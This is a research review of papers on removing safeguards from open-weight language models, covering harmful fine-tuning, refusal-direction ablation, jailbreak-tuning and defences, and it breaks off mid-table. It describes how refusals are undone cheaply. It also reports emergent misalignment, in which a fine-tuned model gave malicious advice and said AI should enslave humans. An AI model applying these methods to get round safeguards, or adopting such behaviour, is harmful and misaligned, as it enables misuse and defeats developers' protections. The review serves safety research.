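# Papers that remove safeguards from open-weight models: what new variants add and what they may displace

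## Open-weight models and why their safeguards can be removed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Well-known language models of this kind include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before release, developers usually train in safeguards against harmful use, most often by teaching the model to refuse requests for help with crime or weapons. Since 2023, many papers have shown that anyone who has the parameters can disable these safeguards by training the model further or by altering its internal activity while it runs. Researchers often call this tampering. Some now question whether they learn anything from each new paper on safeguard removal, and whether work on safeguards that survive tampering would do more good.

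### What the weights hold

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. It writes an answer by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training that the calculation uses. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of its two models has 116.8 billion weights, stored in a file of about 61 gigabytes. Training it took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, but it can run on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller model needs only 16 GB, which a home computer can have.

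That difference in cost explains much of the appeal of open weights. A university group or a small firm can study and adapt a model it could never have afforded to train, and can keep sensitive data on its own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, weighs these benefits against the risks. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run or retrain, so well-resourced actors pose most of the danger with those models.

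Developers set the weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict trillions of words and word fragments, and anything that text contains about chemistry, fraud or computer intrusion affects the weights. Later training shapes how the model answers, including when it refuses. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to train a model to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful questions with safe answers and gradually adjusts the weights until the safe answer becomes the likely one. In preference training, the developer uses pairs of better and worse answers, typically to train a separate scoring model whose scores then guide the main model's training.

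Refusal training changes a model's weights to make it more likely to refuse harmful requests. This objective does not require deleting what the model learned in pretraining, and training on compliant answers to the same requests makes refusal less likely again. Jain and colleagues suggested in 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes that passage at the start of the paper.

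O'Brien and colleagues aimed to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They removed text on dual-use biology from the training data, using a keyword list and, in one version, a trained classifier that reconsidered some of the documents the list had caught. They then trained models from scratch on what was left. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, call this kind of safeguard ignorance-based, as opposed to refusal-based. Stripping out refusals gives an attacker access to dangerous knowledge the model already has, but if the model never learned it, the attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

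Filtering hazardous material out of pretraining data also has limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model that never learned some piece of biology can still use it when a user pastes it into the prompt or a search tool retrieves it. Some harms also don't depend on specialist knowledge. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) interpret the evidence so far as favouring data filtering for whole scientific or engineering domains, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Developers can combine filtering with refusal training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss as having both refusal training and pretraining data filtered for hazardous content, especially on biosecurity.

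### Protections that stay behind on the server

A company that serves a model from its own computers does not rely on refusals alone. It can screen requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. It can also keep logs, look for patterns of abuse, check who its customers are and close accounts. All of this happens around the model, on machines the company controls. Someone who downloads the weights runs the calculation on a private machine, where a request passes through no filter except one the user chose to install, leaves no log that the developer can read and requires no account. Developers can release filters alongside their weights, and Casper and colleagues think this valuable, but they add that a user can switch the filters off trivially. (An open-weight model that a cloud company hosts can sit behind filters like any other. The gap opens when the user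 runs it alone.)

The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. Casper and colleagues compare that case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If gpt-oss-120b had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to use it. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that it would be unable "to revoke access" after release. Hugging Face or GitHub can delete a model from their sites, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but copies on private disks and other sites survive.

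Safeguards also need to be removed only once, because whoever strips them from a model can upload the result, and later users need only know how to download it. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of such copies as a shared international problem because they cross borders as easily as the originals.

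### One request, three attackers

In security research, a threat model is a description of what an attacker can do, knows and wants. Papers on breaking safeguards often conflate three threat models that leave the defender in very different positions. Suppose the attacker wants a fake message from the recipient's bank asking for a password.

**Prompting.** A commercial chatbot will normally refuse the request if it is typed plainly. The attacker can change only the wording, for instance by presenting the message as part of a novel. Researchers call a successful rewording a jailbreak. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the company can still block the answer, notice a run of similar requests and close the account, or retrain the model. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. In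 *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a safeguards tester describes finding attacks, reporting them and working with OpenAI and Anthropic on repairs. Attackers still succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

In **fine-tuning through a company's service**, the customer uploads example conversations, the company trains a private variant of its model on them, and the customer uses that variant without holding its weights. An attacker can therefore change the weights indirectly. If enough of the uploaded examples teach the model to comply, the variant may write the bank message on a plain request. The company can intervene before and after training. Microsoft screens the uploaded data, stops the job if harmful content exceeds a set severity, and tests the resulting model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI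 tests variants in 13 categories and blocks any that fails too often in one of them, according to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*.

Huang and colleagues' survey focuses on this situation. The deliberate attacker's motive, as they describe it, is to incriminate the provider, which makes sense only here because the harmful answer comes from the provider's own server. The situation is also becoming rarer at OpenAI, one of the companies they name. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

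An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't need to disguise a harmful request. They can train the model to comply, or suppress the pattern of internal activity that largely governs whether it refuses (refusal-direction ablation, informally called abliteration). If the altered model writes clumsy fraudulent bank messages, they can start again as often as they like, unobserved. The developer therefore has to act before release. It can filter the training data, train the model to resist tampering, try attacks on the model to see what an attacker would get, release it in stages, or keep the weights private. Filtering would hardly help against fraudulent bank messages, because writing them takes much the same skill as writing honest ones. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them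 laborious.

Fine-tuning through a hosted service and fine-tuning a downloaded copy are easy to confuse in research, because open models are convenient to experiment on. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on a hosted service and demonstrate it on Llama 2, which anyone can download. That is a reasonable experiment, but findings about one setting do not always apply to the other. Hossain and colleagues note that defences applied during or after a customer's fine-tuning require a provider to control the process, so a downloaded model is protected only by what its developer built in beforehand. Some of the attack methods they tested came from papers about covert attacks, which have to get harmful training past a company's checks. That concealment is unnecessary for someone training a private copy, because no company is checking.

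### Accidents, and how researchers keep score

Many people weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally. The term "harmful fine-tuning" covers any further training with that effect, whether by a fraudster or by a hospital adapting a model to its own paperwork. Tse and colleagues class cases like the hospital's as an accident risk, since benign and commonly used datasets can weaken a model's refusals. Huang and colleagues believe that more customers of fine-tuning services upload harmful examples unwittingly than on purpose.

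A defence against accidental removal of safeguards has a different job from a defence against deliberate removal. The hospital would presumably be willing to run a safety test afterwards, or to follow a training recipe that preserves refusals, while the fraudster will skip both. A safeguard that fails under deliberate attack may therefore still be worth having against accidents, and its surviving ordinary fine-tuning is only weak evidence that it would survive an attack.

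Most papers report results in the same few terms. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests with which the attacked model complies. Often a second language model, called a judge model, decides whether each answer is harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn that a judge is often a very imperfect stand-in for what the researchers mean by harm. Utility is how well a model still performs ordinary tasks after an attack or a defence has changed it. Hossain and colleagues compare attacks only where the model keeps at least 90% of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model that loses its refusals can also lose its competence, and may then be of little use to a criminal.

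### The complaint in four claims

Most of the complaint comes from two pieces of writing, neither of them specifically about open-weight models. Javier Rando's essay *do not write jailbreak papers*, published in ICLR Blogposts in April 2025, is mainly about prompting. It even lists interventions on a model's internal activity, which include refusal-direction ablation, among recent examples of new vulnerabilities. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) covers AI security as a whole, from speech recognition to language models. It is therefore an open question whether their arguments apply to safeguard removal. Applied to safeguard removal, the complaint consists of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

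1. Many of the papers present attack variants, methods that exploit an already known weakness in a modified way. Rando sketches the typical case as a new method X′ that gains 5% over method X on models already known to be vulnerable to X.
2. Variants add little to knowledge. Rando grants that incremental work can draw people into the field and build collective understanding, but sees little academic interest in a better attack on an existing vulnerability.
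3. Academic incentives produce the variants. Zhang argues that one new failure is often enough for a publishable attack paper, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt to it.
4. The variants displace better work, above all tamper-resistant safeguards and honest tests of them, by taking the people, reviewing effort, computing power or money that such work would have used. Economists call this crowding out. The claim goes further than Zhang, who wants stronger incentives for defence research and expressly does not ask for fewer attack papers.

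## Harmful fine-tuning: the first results and what later papers added

Whether a paper presents an attack variant depends on what researchers already knew when it appeared. For fine-tuning, most of that knowledge dates from October 2023, when three groups published similar results.

### October 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosts, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They compiled 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5, the worst score. Training on ten harmful examples raised this rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama. Training on a hundred examples raised Llama's rate to 80.0%. The ten-example run on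 OpenAI's service cost less than 20 cents.

None of the test requests appeared among the training examples, so the models had picked up a general tendency to comply. Developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training, but ten were enough to undo much of it. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose to 23.0% instead of 91.8%, but that was still more than ten times the original rate.

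In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that models from several developers shared the weakness. They trained each of eight open-weight models, from five organisations in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, on 100 harmful examples. Before this training, the models gave prohibited answers to between 0% and 25.5% of 200 test questions, and afterwards to between 98% and 99.5%. No model's average score on six tests of ordinary ability fell by more than about one point. The training was entirely in English, yet the altered 13-billion-weight Llama 2 also gave prohibited answers to 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from about 19% in each language.

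The third paper extended the result to a larger model. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, worked on the biggest Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, on one graphics processor and a budget under $200. They used LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused 5. Its score on a general knowledge test went from 62% to 63%. (Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, which is a weaker measure than harmfulness, since a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer.)

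### Newer models, images and smaller bills

Some later papers mainly repeated the experiment on something new. *Badllama 3* (2024) did so for Llama 3, the next generation. Removing the safeguards on a single processor took one minute for the model with 8 billion weights and 30 minutes for the one with 70 billion. The paper estimates that the same job took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. The 2023 papers had already made it predictable that Llama 3's safeguards could be removed, so the new information is mostly how little computing time it takes, which is useful to anyone hoping that the computing required will deter attackers.

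Later work also examined models that read images as well as text. In 2023, Qi and colleagues had trained Llama 2 on harmless conversations about pictures, and its harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 18.8%. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) looked more closely at LLaVA, a model of this type, and found harmful samples in its training data. Retraining without them only partly restored safety. The paper also found that LoRA left the models less safe than full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, even though LoRA changes far less of the model. The two methods gave similar results once the harmful samples were removed, so LoRA apparently learns more readily from a small number of bad examples.

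Huang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of short texts, with a growing share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. The model gave more harmful answers as that share rose, but its classification accuracy barely changed, so a customer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the damage. The model's internal activity on refusal examples also drifted further from its starting point as the share rose. The researchers think this drift may explain the damage, although the evidence is only that the two rise together.

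### Harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues unexpectedly found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless. After they fine-tuned their two models on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. They suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training as it learned new material, or that training it to be more helpful might conflict with its training to refuse. They did not establish which examples were responsible.

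*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) ranked harmless examples by their similarity to harmful ones, measured using either the model's internal activity or the changes to its weights that each example would cause. After training on 100 top-ranked Alpaca examples, Llama 2 complied with as many as 71.0% of harmful requests, compared with 13.0% after 100 random ones and 65.8% after 100 openly harmful examples. The top-ranked examples were often lists, bullet points or maths problems. This may be partly because directions for committing a crime are also often written as a list of steps.

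These percentages can be compared only within this paper. Fine-tuning the same Llama model on the full Alpaca dataset gave 34.6% here and 16.1% in the 2023 experiments, but the two teams used different test requests and judge models.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) proposes a more general account, in which harmful and harmless data do damage in the same way, by teaching the model to comply where it would have refused. A model can learn that shift from innocent requests and carry it over to dangerous ones. In the experiments, this happened only when the training examples differed enough from the model's existing behaviour and the model could not account for the difference with a narrow, superficial cue. With the size of the difference held constant, whether such a cue was available changed harmful compliance roughly tenfold. The attack weakened safeguards in all three models tested. If the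 account is right, screening uploaded data for harmful content is at best a partial defence.

### The first few words of an answer

A team again led by Xiangyu Qi offered the most influential explanation of why so little training is enough. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Because a model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, the probability of a complete harmful answer is a product:

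P(harmful answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(remaining tokens | request and first token)

If safety training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero, and the model looks safe when its developer tests it. But the second factor can stay as high as before, so little prevents the model from continuing once something gets it past its usual opening.

Training may turn out this way for two reasons. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, and nobody naturally writes an answer that starts explaining a burglary and then stops. Developers also train models by scoring answers the models produce themselves. A model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so the scoring rarely penalises it for continuing one.

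Several observations support the explanation. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with either "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The probabilities that the two versions assigned to tokens in harmful answers differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the probabilities of the early tokens most, and six small updates to the weights raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. He et al. had similarly found that the first ten tokens of an answer gave a better signal for ranking examples.

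In one test of this idea, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on answers that start out harmful and then switch to a refusal. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 57.0% of the time before this training and 4.5% of the time afterwards. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove the retrained model's safeguards, though in several cases less thoroughly than it removed the original model's.

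In the other experiment they limited how far fine-tuning could shift the first five tokens, and constrained the rest only weakly.

| Model, after training on 100 harmful examples | Attack success, ordinary fine-tuning | Attack success, opening protected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 81.6% | 1.9% |

The models still learned ordinary tasks about as well in most cases. The largest drop was in maths, where Llama scored 37.4% instead of 41.7%. This experiment is the best evidence that the opening tokens matter in fine-tuning, because protecting a handful of them prevented most of the damage. This defence suits only a company that runs the training for its customers. The deepened model's failure suggests that depth alone doesn't make a safeguard durable either.

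*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) returned to the question of depth, comparing a new training method with a standard one on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, the new method suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one. It also made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of the answer. Shallow safeguards therefore seem to result from particular training methods, which developers can change.

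### Training a model to fall for jailbreaks

Until about 2024, researchers mostly treated jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning as separate ways past a safeguard. Jailbreak-tuning combines them by training a model to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak. The term comes from a 2024 paper, and a largely overlapping team developed the idea much further in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). They tested it on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and on two small open-weight models, scoring answers from 0 to 1 for being specific and convincing as well as for complying. Under the constraints of this test, ordinary harmful fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's score to about 0.35. The strongest form of jailbreak-tuning scored near the maximum on all the main hosted models.

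The result also connected research on jailbreak prompts with research on fine-tuning, because jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts tended to work better in fine-tuning too. A developer might therefore find the worst fine-tuning risks by testing prompts, which is much cheaper. Murphy and colleagues warn that the correlation rests on few data points, and they say they cannot fully explain why adding a jailbreak has such a large effect. In some models, even additions with no obvious connection to safety made the attack more severe, but this effect was inconsistent in Llama and Qwen.

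On the two open-weight models, jailbreak-tuning had its clearest advantage when the attacker had little harmful data or computing time. With enough of both, every attack in the comparison was about equally harmful. The advantage should therefore often be smaller on a private copy of an open-weight model, where no company limits the training. However, Hossain and colleagues still ranked jailbreak-tuning as typically the most severe attack in TamperBench.

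### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code without telling the user. It gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. Earlier work had not predicted this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, and according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) they found it by accident. The broad effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code mattered as well as the code itself.

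*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from the safeguard removal described in the 2023 papers. A model with emergent misalignment may behave badly without being asked to. This is a different kind of accident for someone adapting an open-weight model in good faith, and a test that only counts refusals could miss it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and found that training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also caused it, more strongly than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

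The leading explanation is that fine-tuning shifts the model towards a malicious persona. While learning to predict human text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. A malicious speaker would give bad advice, so a model trained on bad advice in one field may fit the examples most quickly by adopting that character in general. In support of this, researchers have found patterns of internal activity that they can strengthen or suppress to produce more or less misbehaviour. But a pattern found in a model that already misbehaves could be either a cause of the misbehaviour or a by-product. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore identified the pattern before any fine-tuning, intervened on it, and compared the results with interventions on random patterns, which gives better evidence for a pre-existing cause.

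The explanation remains disputed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects that it depends on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals, and asks whether the original model already represents the narrow and broad cases as similar, which would make the spread less surprising. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly. This finding fits either account. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes the cause as contested.

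### Six training methods on four models

By 2026, researchers had removed safeguards with many training methods, but they usually tested only one or two at a time. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), compared six methods on the same four open-weight models (Llama 3.1, GLM-4, Gemma 2 and Mistral), each with 7 to 9 billion weights. Four of the methods were supervised fine-tuning, and the other two, DPO and ORPO, were preference training. Three judge models voted on the answers to 1,900 harmful requests.

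The models differed more than the 2023 results would suggest. Gemma 2 withstood every method except ORPO, which was also the most effective overall. When the researchers tried to restore the safeguards, DPO generally worked best, though it somewhat weakened Llama's ordinary abilities.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each method trains a model to do. DPO trains it only to favor one answer over another, which in an attack makes refusal less likely but gives the model little direction about what to write instead. ORPO also trains it to reproduce the preferred answer, so the model learns a replacement for the refusal. Restoring safety differs because safe answers vary widely. Training the model to imitate safe examples tends to teach their wording, while training it to compare answers carries over better to new requests.

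To check this, they examined which words Gemma 2 favoured at successive stages of its calculation. In the original model, words of apology dominated the later stages. Expressions of hesitation replaced them after DPO, and harmful content replaced them after ORPO. The illustration is vivid, but the published discussion relies on a single question. The paper is also inconsistent about DPO as an attack, placing it in the second tier of methods in one passage and calling it largely ineffective in another. All four models date from 2024, so newer models may not share Gemma's resistance.

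In the same comparison, the models had different strengths and weaknesses across categories of harm before the attacks. After a successful attack, their profiles were much alike and seemed to depend on the training data, so a developer's extra work on one category apparently had little remaining effect.

| Paper | Known before | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | A few examples undo refusals in smaller models | The same for a 70-billion-weight model, for under $200 |
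| He and colleagues, 2024 | Harmless data can weaken safeguards | Which harmless examples do the most damage |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Very little training is enough | An explanation, tested by protecting an answer's opening |
| *Badllama 3*, 2024 | Llama 2 loses its refusals cheaply | A newer model, in minutes |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025 | Insecure code causes broad misbehaviour | Wrong advice in many other fields does too |
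| Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | Prompts and fine-tuning each defeat safeguards | Evidence that the two weaknesses are linked |
| Zhang and colleagues, ACL 2026 | Several training methods work separately | A side-by-side comparison, with one model resisting five of six |
| *Safety Offset Learning*, 2026 | Some harmless examples do more damage than others | Two conditions under which the damage spreads to harmful requests |

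## Refusal-direction ablation: the first result and what later papers added

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) showed that one pattern in a model's internal activity largely controls refusals, so an attacker can disable them without fine-tuning.

### One pattern in thirteen models

While a model processes a request, its internal activity at any moment is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed combination of increases and decreases in those numbers. The activity can lie further or less far along a direction, as a town can lie further north or south. Researchers had already found directions that track sentiment, topic and whether a statement is true.

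Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, and in each they found a direction that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. This direction might only have reflected violent vocabulary in the requests, or accompanied refusal without producing it, so they tested what happened when they changed it. When they suppressed the direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, which showed that refusal depends on it. Strengthening it was enough to make the models refuse harmless requests. A Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

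The team could also make the change permanent by editing the weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, this cost less than $5 in computing and required no examples of harmful answers. The altered models scored about the same as the originals on most tests of ordinary ability, but consistently did worse on a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The attack's success depended partly on the default instructions that developers place before a user's request, which anyone running a private copy can leave out. The altered 70-billion-weight Llama 2 complied with 4.4% of harmful test requests with Meta's instructions in place and 62.9% without them.

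In one small model, the researchers also found that a jailbreak made of apparently meaningless text suppressed the same direction, which suggested that prompt attacks and weight changes can exploit a common weakness. They called their work an existence proof and acknowledged that they did not know what the direction represents. It might stand for "harm" or "danger" and only indirectly for refusal. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and a model's activity can still mark a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped the model from refusing it.

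### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a different search method and found more directions that control refusal. Every model they tested had regions of up to five dimensions in which any direction had this effect. They also showed that directions at right angles to each other are not necessarily independent, because suppressing one can weaken the other later in the calculation. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if suppressing either one left the strength of the other unchanged throughout, and several pairs met this test. Refusal in a small Gemma model apparently has more than one mechanism, since suppressing more of these independent directions together steadily raised the attack success rate, and suppressing four or more raised it above the rate for the original direction.

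Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question is too vague or asks for something they cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 groups of such requests and found clearly different directions for them. But strengthening any of these directions had almost the same effect, making the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information. Suppressing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the groups unrelated to safety.

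These results are compatible with the 2024 finding, because more directions may be able to control refusal than an attacker has to suppress. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measured how many an attacker has to suppress. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it, beyond which adding more helps little. In two small models, one direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training. When a model was instructed to refuse everything, even five directions did not fully capture the behaviour.

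The single-direction account looks weaker for some newer models, especially reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), suppressing one direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but refusal was harder to separate from general ability than in ordinary chat models. In Winninger's *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), one direction was enough for the smaller Qwen3 models but not for those with 8 billion weights or more. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the best single direction in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reversed only 4% of refusals while leaving the answers coherent. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, because Arditi and colleagues succeeded with a 72-billion-weight model. Failing to find a suitable direction also doesn't prove that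 none exists.

### Across languages

Arditi and colleagues worked in English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues translated the requests into 13 other languages and found that suppressing the English direction made models comply with harmful requests more often in all of them. Suppressing directions found in German, Chinese or Thai also worked across languages, generally bringing compliance close to 90% or above. The models seem to use much the same refusal mechanism in many languages.

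Translating a request can be enough to get past a safeguard. Before any alteration, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. The researchers traced this to a problem that arises before the refusal mechanism acts. Outside English, the models' internal activity often doesn't separate harmful requests well from harmless ones, so the mechanism receives a weaker signal.

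Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little digital text and few language tools. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on one Qwen model in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The unaltered model already complied with 24.7%, 87.9% and 92.0% of harmful requests in these languages, so a high rate after the intervention could be misleading. Ivanova therefore calculated how many of the remaining refusals the intervention removed:

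share removed = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

By this measure, the English direction worked well in all four languages and the Belarusian one in all but Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no useful effect even in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that directions from such poorly protected languages do not reliably control refusal in any language. One sizeable exception in the reported figures is the Tajik direction's effect in Belarusian, where it raised compliance from about 25% to 72%. Even so, this small replication narrows the earlier claim mainly to languages where safety training has worked at least partly.

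### Training refusal to be harder to suppress

Once researchers knew of the direction, they could also train models to refuse without it. Yu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, did this by simulating its removal during training, which made three models more robust to a wide range of attacks. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, reviews this line of work and reports that the method also cut ablation's success rate from 53% to 10% on Llama 3 8B.

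Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that the extra directions in existing models provide little protection, because suppressing a single direction still disabled refusal in four models. They therefore train in rounds, each time suppressing all the refusal directions found so far and training the model to refuse without them. Across six jailbreak methods, the average attack success rate fell to 1.6%, while the models still answered 88.5% of benign test requests. The 1.6% figure is for attacks by prompt, but someone who has the weights can also search for the new directions.

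A simpler remedy may be to vary how training refusals begin. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, linked the concentrated refusal mechanism of an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights to training refusals that all open in much the same way. Qi and colleagues found similar uniformity in Llama 2, which began nearly all its refusals with one of two phrases. More varied openings could spread the mechanism out and make it harder to suppress. If Labunets's result holds for larger models, developers could gain some resistance to ablation just by rewriting their training examples.

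Some kinds of safety training don't have this effect. In one 7-billion-parameter model included in Young's review, adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier stage of the computation but left it concentrated in a few dimensions.

### Variants that make removal easier

All these papers used the direction to understand refusal or to protect it. Other work has mainly made refusal easier to remove. The 2024 paper both helped explain how models refuse and gave attackers a cheaper way to remove refusal.

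According to Young, most later methods that remove a single direction try to reduce damage to the model's other abilities. Some also automate choices previously made by hand. Work on these methods rarely tests the assumption that one direction controls refusal. Several of the methods are described mainly in blog posts, and the two preprints in this group tested only models with 14 billion weights or fewer. These methods are the clearest examples so far of attack variants in Rando's sense.

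Methods that remove several directions are harder to classify. Wollschläger and colleagues removed independent directions in combination to answer a question about the model: whether those directions did different things. Without such a comparison, a higher success rate from a larger change to the weights would be much weaker evidence about how refusal works.

One recent variant adjusts the weights through a general optimisation process instead of using a direction. Its developer reports that direction-based removal works easily on older models but tends to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. If this is true, newer models resist a well-known attack, and a new variant was needed to show that they remain vulnerable. Young published the first independent test of the variant in November 2026, comparing it with the direction-based methods.

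### Five pairs of older and newer models

Young compared five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family, 9 to 23 months apart. Young applied three direction-based methods and the optimised variant to every model, and a fourth direction-based method to the small Qwen pair. Each method had the same nominal amount of searching and the same limit on one measure of how much it changed the model's ordinary behaviour. A judge model then counted refusals of 972 harmful requests not used in the search. If the newer model still refused more of them than the older one, Young counted its safeguards as harder to remove.

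The table shows the change in refusal rate from the older to the newer release, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more.

| Pair | Before removal | After direction-based removal (average) | After the optimised variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
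| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
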